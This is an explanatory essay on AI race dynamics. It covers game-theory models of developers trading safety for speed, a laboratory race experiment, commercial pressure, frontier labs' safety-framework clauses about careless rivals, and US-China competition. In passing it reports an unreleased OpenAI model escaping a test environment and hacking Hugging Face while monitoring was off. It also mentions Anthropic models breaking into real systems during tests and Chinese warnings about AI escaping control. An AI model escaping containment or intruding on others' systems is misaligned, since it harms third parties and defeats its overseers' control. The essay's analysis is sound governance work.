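More information usually makes disaster more likely. For two teams with full enmity and μ at 2, the formula gives full safety and no disasters if neither team knows either team's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut corners to compensate, and the chance of disaster is 33%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 42%.

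The last figure is the highest because the leading team now knows exactly how much safety it can keep without being overtaken. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can overtake it by choosing anything below 0.5. At full enmity the second team will do so, since it gets nothing from losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, e, so it keeps almost no safety in a very close race between bitter rivals.

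The exception is when enmity is low and skill matters little. Disaster is then less likely if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams, and both enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. It is still lowest, at 50%, if they know no one's capability, including their own.

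This is compatible with the assurance game, where developers need to know more about each other, because the two games involve different knowledge. Trust depends on knowing whether a rival is being careful, while the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues comes from knowing how close the rival is. An inspector who could confirm a rival's precautions without revealing its progress would help in both games, though such inspections may be hard to arrange.

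The percentages mean little because, in the model, no team can decline to take part or consider a disaster worse than losing to a hated rival. Abraham and colleagues point out that the model also leaves out what makes competitors invest in the race.

### States that can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two competing states that can wait to deploy a new technology while they gradually learn about it. Luck determines which state learns faster. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Deploying the most powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. Once a state fully understands the technology, it can use it safely.

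Stafford and colleagues find that a closer race can be more or less dangerous, depending on the enmity between the states and the strength of the one that is behind. They compare the states to runners near the finish. A runner who is far behind gives up, and two who are neck and neck may not risk being caught cheating, but one who is only somewhat behind might still win, though only by cutting a corner. If enmity is high and the lagging state has a decent chance of winning with its current capabilities, the danger falls as it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is too weak to win, the danger rises as it catches up. Holding a rival back could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, while reducing enmity never increases the risk in this model.

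Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both hold off while one is ahead, and use only the safer version if the other catches up. Safety research that lowered the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

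The same thing can happen in the worked game. With D at 600, two developers who trust each other are both careful, and the risk is 2%. Suppose a safety breakthrough cuts the danger from hurrying from 10% to 8%. Hurrying while the rival is careful is now worth 92 − 48 = 44, more than the 37 from being careful too. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, both developers hurry, and the risk rises from 2% to 8%.

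Safety research can still be useful. Competitors already deploying their most dangerous systems gain from anything that makes those systems safer, and Stafford and colleagues say this is more likely when enmity is high. But small improvements appear to be worth less than large ones. Stafford and colleagues assume that states find the least dangerous outcome when several are possible, so the real risks could be higher.

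### When regulation helps

If haste has benefits, a rule against it could do harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when it would. In its model, developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is earning more. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

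If a race will end soon, only the final prize matters. Two safe developers share the prize, while two unsafe developers share it s times sooner but lose it with probability p. Developers as a group are better off being safe if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p is above 1 − 1/s.

The behaviour that is best for the group may not spread. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one, and two developers of the same kind split it equally. If half of all developers are unsafe, they win three times as much of the prize on average as the safe ones, so safe behaviour spreads only if 3 × s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

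If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers choose to work safely without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they work unsafely even though they would all do better by being safe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for the developers as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that forcing them to be safe would do harm.

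Some developers in the model begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it doesn't change the thresholds here, because an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it. With more than two competitors, the range where regulation helps is wider, and no level of risk makes everyone careful voluntarily. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, and one is enough to beat the developers who are careful.

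If the prize is far away, income along the way matters more and safe developers do well, but they can then be too careful. Han and colleagues find that when the risk is low, less monitoring of unsafe work would raise average earnings.

However, the "social welfare" in this model is what the developers earn. A setback costs them their money but hurts nobody outside the race, so the 33% threshold can't be applied to a risk like loss of control. If each setback also cost the public ten times what safe development would have earned in the same time, the threshold would drop to about 4%. Regulation can be useless or harmful in some races, but for large AI risk the harmful range is probably much smaller than the model implies.

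### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that people respond to rivals in a calculating way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people actually responded in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

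Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

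In a race of average length, two players who were always safe could expect 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So players in the two riskier groups had a lot to gain if both were always safe.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was practically zero (−0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. They had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant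 effect.

The rival's behaviour predicted a player's choice better. In the main analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. In the type of analysis planned in advance, though, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was statistically significant only in an analysis that also included each player's first move, and then barely (p = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival hadn't, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns while exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and caution that the patterns don't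 establish cause and effect.

The rules may also explain why the maximum risk had so little effect. A single Unsafe round was enough to beat someone who was always safe, and in a nine-round race it carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even when the maximum was 90%, a player facing such an opponent could win the whole prize instead of half by accepting a 10% chance of a setback.

The players had a few pounds at stake and two minutes for each decision, while companies have boards, lawyers, reputations, and staff who can object or resign. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody was risking other people's lives. Every player also had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the haste was due to competition without a comparison group of people who developed the technology alone. The experiment does offer some support for the modest claim that people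 with no special taste for risk tend to rush when a rival rushes, which is why trust is so important in an assurance game.

### One winner, slow safety and shared risk

Most of these models have a single winner. If the prize in the worked game were split, with 70 for the hasty developer and 30 for the careful one, the game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a D of 175 instead of 512. A split prize better describes ordinary business, since several companies sell frontier models at the same time. A single winner fits a theory about superintelligence, in which whoever has it first can stop everyone else from getting it or defeat them if they do. Nobody knows whether that theory is true, but people who doubt it have less reason to race.

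The models also assume that safety slows developers down. Some safety work doesn't, because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product, and companies may compete to offer one (the race to the top). If a hasty developer beat a careful one only 60% of the time, the change in the worked game would occur at a D of about 63. Similarly, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take every precaution when skill matters enough. But testing a finished model for months, or halting a training run, does take time.

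How much of the risk developers share depends on the disaster. In the worked game, D is the harm to the developer, which may be far less than the harm to everyone else, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If criminals used its model in an attack that did 10,000 units of damage, but the company could lose at most 200, it would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Extinction, however, would also kill the company's executives, their families and their investors. A shared belief in the danger is therefore more likely to restrain companies when they fear extinction than when they fear misuse that mostly hurts other people.

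### Is it a race at all?

In every version of the worked game so far, the best response to a hasty rival is to hurry. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey of AI researchers, disputes this. Grace argued in Time in 2023 that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing could be the losing move. Grace compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully.

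In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that companies are trying to build AI as fast as they can, but argues that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. Chess champions might compete fiercely at chess when all the prizes are for checkers. Or several cities might each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city would have poor reason to join in just because other cities were doing it.

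This objection depends on how much danger a second hasty developer adds. In the worked game it adds none. The risk is 10% whether one developer hurries or both do, so being careful doesn't reduce the risk once a rival hurries. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% when both hurry. With D at 600, a developer with a hasty rival can expect −60 if it is careful and 40 − 120 = −80 if it hurries. It should now be careful whatever the rival does, even if it doesn't trust the rival. The philosophy teacher made a similar concession to a reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, agreeing that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, and the risk is high enough, each side should prefer to pause even if the other doesn't.

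Which version is more accurate probably depends on the danger. Every powerful system is another chance to lose control, which supports Grace's version unless the first system determines the outcome before anyone builds a second. A second careless release may add little risk of misuse if the first has already given criminals what they need.

Grace also recognises that a race can be bad for society and still good for the people in it. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to the public, but it matters to the companies' investors, so the race may be real for them.

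The objection works better against the claim that rivals can never be persuaded to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, talking doesn't help unless somebody also changes the payoffs. But if rivals are racing because they have misjudged their own interests, showing them the mistake might be enough to stop them.

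## How commercial pressure shapes AI companies' decisions

Companies may race because they have misjudged their own interests, many of which are financial. A frontier developer has investors to repay, customers to keep and expensive staff to hire. Each of these pressures can make caution costly, even for executives who take the danger seriously.

### What a delay costs

Investors have paid mostly for future profits. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row, while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, about the size of the American economy.

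As a rough calculation, suppose a company is worth $2 trillion, the valuation Anthropic's offering could reach, and its owners expect a return of 10% a year. If a two-week pause delays all future profits by two weeks, the company loses about 0.4% of its value, or $7 billion. Owners who care only about money should still want the pause if it lowers the chance of a company-destroying disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. But if rivals keep going and permanently take 5% of the company's business, the pause has to lower that chance by more than 5 points. Because most of the loss comes from rivals taking business, owners may support a pause only if rivals pause too.

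A stock market listing could add to the commercial pressure, because shareholders who dislike a delay can sell the same day. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. This legal form protects directors who choose caution, but it doesn't reduce the money the company loses by being cautious.

Customers add pressure too, because a business can often switch to a better model without rewriting much of its software. How much this encourages haste depends on what customers can see. They notice when a model deletes their files, which gives developers a commercial reason to prevent it, but they can't easily tell how closely a developer watched the model during training.

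Such monitoring is expensive. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, adding detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", but that is an overstatement because OpenAI leaves some of its computing unmonitored. For the same money, a company gets about a sixth less work from monitored models than a rival gets from running them unmonitored.

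Competition for staff adds to AI companies' costs. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and says its competitors have offered top engineers eight or nine figures. A company with such costs needs new investors or fast-growing sales. High pay also makes it harder for outside watchdogs to recruit people who understand the technology as well as the developers do.

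AI companies don't have to pay for much of the harm they cause other people. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The monitoring that might have caught the attack wasn't running. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated the model. Hugging Face therefore bore part of the risk of a test that gave OpenAI information about its own models.

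After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Commercial pressure therefore doesn't determine every decision, but OpenAI slowed down only after a breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Ten days after announcing the slowdown, it began training the more powerful model it later told reporters about.

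### When a rival drops its safeguards

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, published rules on which dangers they test their models for and what they will do when they find one. These frameworks are the best documentary evidence of how much a company will let its rivals' behaviour affect its own.

OpenAI added an explicit rule to the version of its Preparedness Framework released on April 15, 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line.

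The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter conditions than that line suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then lower its safeguards for that type of danger only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

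If two companies both followed this rule, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's, but both could still weaken them to just above the level of a third company that had no such rule. The test of overall risk is also easier to pass than it looks. If ten developers each added a 1% chance of catastrophe, each could call its own share small, though together they would impose a risk of nearly 10%.

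OpenAI's internal safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A careless rival can therefore affect an ordinary release decision, and the duty to announce a change doesn't explicitly apply to this assessment. The advisers only make recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. In the April 2025 version, it had said it expected to do so before any model reached the "Critical" level, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on September 1, rating Astra "Critical" for hacking, the company still linked to the April 2025 version. Who will apply the rules is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but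 OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Anthropic made the larger change. Its original policy of September 2023 contained a promise that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. In a footnote, however, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a rival passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

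On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

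Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic speedup in AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. The third promise applies to any model. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

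In the assurance game, the sensible strategy is to be careful when you trust your rival to be careful, and Anthropic's promises largely follow it. But if a careless rival is level with Anthropic or close behind, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing and doesn't promise to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained, bluntly but mostly fairly, that the company would no longer withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

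Anthropic must still justify itself in public if it uses this freedom. When it relies on the argument that its models add little to a high risk created by the whole industry, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. This defence would be stronger if Anthropic had first tried harder to keep the promise.

 

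Google DeepMind commits itself to less than OpenAI does. It wrote in its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". That version dropped an earlier warning that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on April 17, 2026, kept the passage about similar protection. Unlike OpenAI's rule, this passage doesn't specify what a careless rival would have to do to trigger it, and it sets no minimum that Google DeepMind must keep to. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

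### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

Behind these clauses lies an argument that safety-minded developers have used to explain why they build frontier AI at all. It has three premises:

1. A rival would build the same technology at about the same time anyway.
2. The outcome is safer if we take part.
3. Our taking part doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

There is good evidence that AI companies quickly follow their rivals' advances. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed security experts by June 2026, and by September OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI wrote that advanced capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" as techniques spread and competitors adapt.

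But a rival that copies the leader's techniques might not have developed them on its own. The premise is therefore most plausible for a mid-ranked company and least plausible for the leader, which by Karpf's account is Anthropic. And if five companies each carry on because the other four would, any one of them can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, even though the technology would arrive much later if they all stopped.

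Whether a careful company makes the outcome safer by developing AI depends on whether its system replaces a careless rival's or is built alongside it. Suppose the rival's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the careful company's carries 5%. If only the first system built matters, and each company is equally likely to build it, the careful company's entry lowers the risk from 10% to 7.5%. If both systems get built and their risks are independent, its entry raises the total risk to 14.5%. To keep the total at 10%, the careful company would have to get its rival to cut the risk of its own system from 10% to about 5.3%.

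Outsiders also have trouble telling which company is the careful one. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These incidents make it harder for either company to base an argument on its own carefulness, though they don't prove that the two are equally careful.

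The harm from bringing the technology forward depends on how quickly safety research is reducing the risk. In the favourable case, the careful company's entry cuts the risk from 10% to 7.5%. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, launching about 2.7 years earlier would cancel that benefit. If it removes half each year, launching five months earlier would be enough. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress or how much a single company speeds up the field. However, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each extra firm shifts resources from safety to speed, which gives some reason to expect that a new company would speed up the field.

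The argument can succeed, but only if the first system matters most and the careful company has little effect on the timing. It is much less useful to a developer that fears losing control of any powerful system, including its own.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic mainly by pointing to its influence over other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he argued that Anthropic could reduce the risk from everyone's models by starting a "race to the top". Rivals could adopt the safety techniques it published, and its good practices would attract talented people and push other companies to match them. Amodei says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

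The most concrete part of the defence concerns hiring. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He describes a similar but less regular effect among customers and the media. On this account, competition for staff can make developers more careful, although it also makes them need more money.

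Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. The race to the top works better for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission, and that its record on the whole vindicates the approach. But a footnote to the essay weakens the case for leading by saying that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. A company could therefore accept somewhat less influence in exchange for speeding up the field less.

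Competition for recruits can also encourage only some safety practices. A rival will copy a practice if the recruits it attracts are worth more than the practice costs. That may be true of publishing a risk report or letting staff raise concerns, but it is much less likely to be true of halting a large training run for six months. If the most safety-minded candidates go to Anthropic, fewer may also remain at its rivals to argue for caution.

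Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic hasn't delayed its share offering. A company could sell shares and still slow its research, so the offering alone doesn't prove that Amodei puts commerce first. Karpf argues more convincingly that financial pressure weakens good intentions in predictable ways, and that Anthropic can revise any voluntary proposal that gets in its way. For example, it replaced its promise to pause.

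Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, but this criticism fits the record less well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. Karpf could reply that Amodei favours rules Anthropic already follows, which would burden its rivals more. That may be true, but a rule can help the company that proposed it and still make everyone safer.

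### Has one company's caution spread?

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice spreading among AI companies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Within two and a half years of Anthropic's first version, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had listed twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

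The dates fit Amodei's account, but they don't show how much of the spread Anthropic caused. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish frameworks, so several of the later ones may have resulted more from that promise than from competition for staff. The number of frameworks is also a poor measure of how strict they are. Weaker commitments may spread between companies in the same way. Anthropic's policy had its footnote about careless rivals by October 2024, OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause ten months after that. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it also hopes they will copy the new risk reports.

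Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, spread faster. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, as part of Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Two months later, on November 16, OpenAI announced its own program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Again, Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence. OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face breach, and Amodei notes that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

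Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and they can threaten large fines. An AI evaluator without that backing is more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will also be tempted to apply for jobs at the company. OpenAI's arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which might reduce that temptation, but they don't give the evaluators any power to stop a training run. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would at least prevent a company from sending them away when acting on their findings would cost it money.

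## The argument that a country must not fall behind

An American law could stop American developers from undercutting one another on safety, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. President Donald Trump and his allies have repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

The strongest version of the argument is that the country that leads in AI will gain lasting power over the others, and that losing to a rival would be worse than the extra risk of hurrying. On this view, the rival won't hold back, so restraint would only change who leads. Proponents also argue that a country that is ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, which a country that is behind can't do.

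Trump gave the clearest official version of this argument on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the country's edge would threaten national security.

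Trump's version of the argument does not weigh the risks, because he mostly denies the danger. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president. The argument is more interesting when it comes from people who think AI could be catastrophic, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence.

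Even the Trump administration has sometimes put safety before speed. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity protections. Three months later, Trump still thought the United States was ahead in AI.

### What a few months are worth

Whether a lead brings lasting power depends on what the leader can do before its rival catches up. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but that lead didn't bring lasting control over its rival. The lead in AI is shorter. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months.

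A nine-month lead would matter more if AI sped up the rest of technology. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress.

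That would be a large military advantage, but perhaps not a decisive one against a country with nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

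Katzke and Futerman argue that the lead would be decisive only if superintelligence brought a sudden leap in military power. If the gains came gradually, other countries could build their own systems and keep up, or see defeat coming and interfere. Spies could also steal the leader's models. So the claim about lasting power holds only if AI improves itself very quickly and the leader keeps its secrets. Otherwise, a country that was a few months behind might lose money and influence, but probably not its independence.

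### What China says about its intentions

Chinese officials have been planning for a loss of control over AI for at least two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a September 2024 safety framework overseen by the country's internet regulator. Its drafters couldn't rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle.

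In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued more specific rules, telling developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, though a law is still some way off.

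The strongest warning came in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone.

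But the essay doesn't propose that China slow down. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits along with room for industry to experiment, and blames "individual countries" for damaging trust with export controls and exclusive clubs. The proposed cooperation would begin with projects on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, which would not delay frontier models, and would take up harder subjects later.

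Other evidence gives more support to the argument for racing. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The day after Amodei's appeal, China's state security minister wrote that the best American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited that plan to argue that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

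Official statements may also be insincere, particularly when they come from a country that would gain time if the leading country paused. Still, Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public words or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. A company's roadmap isn't a national crash programme, and a country that wants to get richer would be expected to invest heavily in ordinary AI.

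The evidence makes it likely that China won't stop alone. But China's documents leave open whether it would slow down if the United States did, which is the question that matters if the two countries are in an assurance game.

### How far ahead the United States is

The gap is much wider in computing power than in models. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public records that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye, who work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

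Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 in early 2028. That would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Chips are China's main obstacle in the AI race with the US. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's chips will supply roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. But China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026) say in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that this could help it narrow the gap.

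Comparing single sites understates China's computing power, because its companies also rent capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's. But capacity spread across many sites is harder to use for one big training run, and foreign governments could cut it off.

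Chinese developers have done well with the resources they have. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, Zhou (2026) notes that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came fourth in a ranking of 189 models after its release in July. Zhou thinks the gap is still narrowing, but Ahmed warns that it could widen. Such rankings also leave out the stronger models that American companies haven't released.

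If a lead of months is as valuable as the racers believe, the United States could protect it by withholding chips from China, without anyone having to build AI less carefully. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Yet the Trump administration has allowed H200 exports under certain conditions, which is harder to justify if it also rejects delays for safety because China might catch up.

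Export controls also add to the distrust that Qing Yuan complains about, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, holding back a rival can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's most attractive claim is that a country well in front could use part of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment and make its systems safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. In its model of two states, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when they are level. But the paper also describes cases in which the leader pauses and the state behind it speeds up to overtake.

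A nine-month lead would reduce risk only slightly unless research moved fast. If research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the slower of the two rates used earlier for Bostrom's planner, nine months would lower a 10% risk to about 9.2%. If it removed half each year, the risk would fall to about 5.9%. That would be well worth having, but only if whoever was ahead used up the lead by slowing down, and Trump talks about the lead as something to keep.

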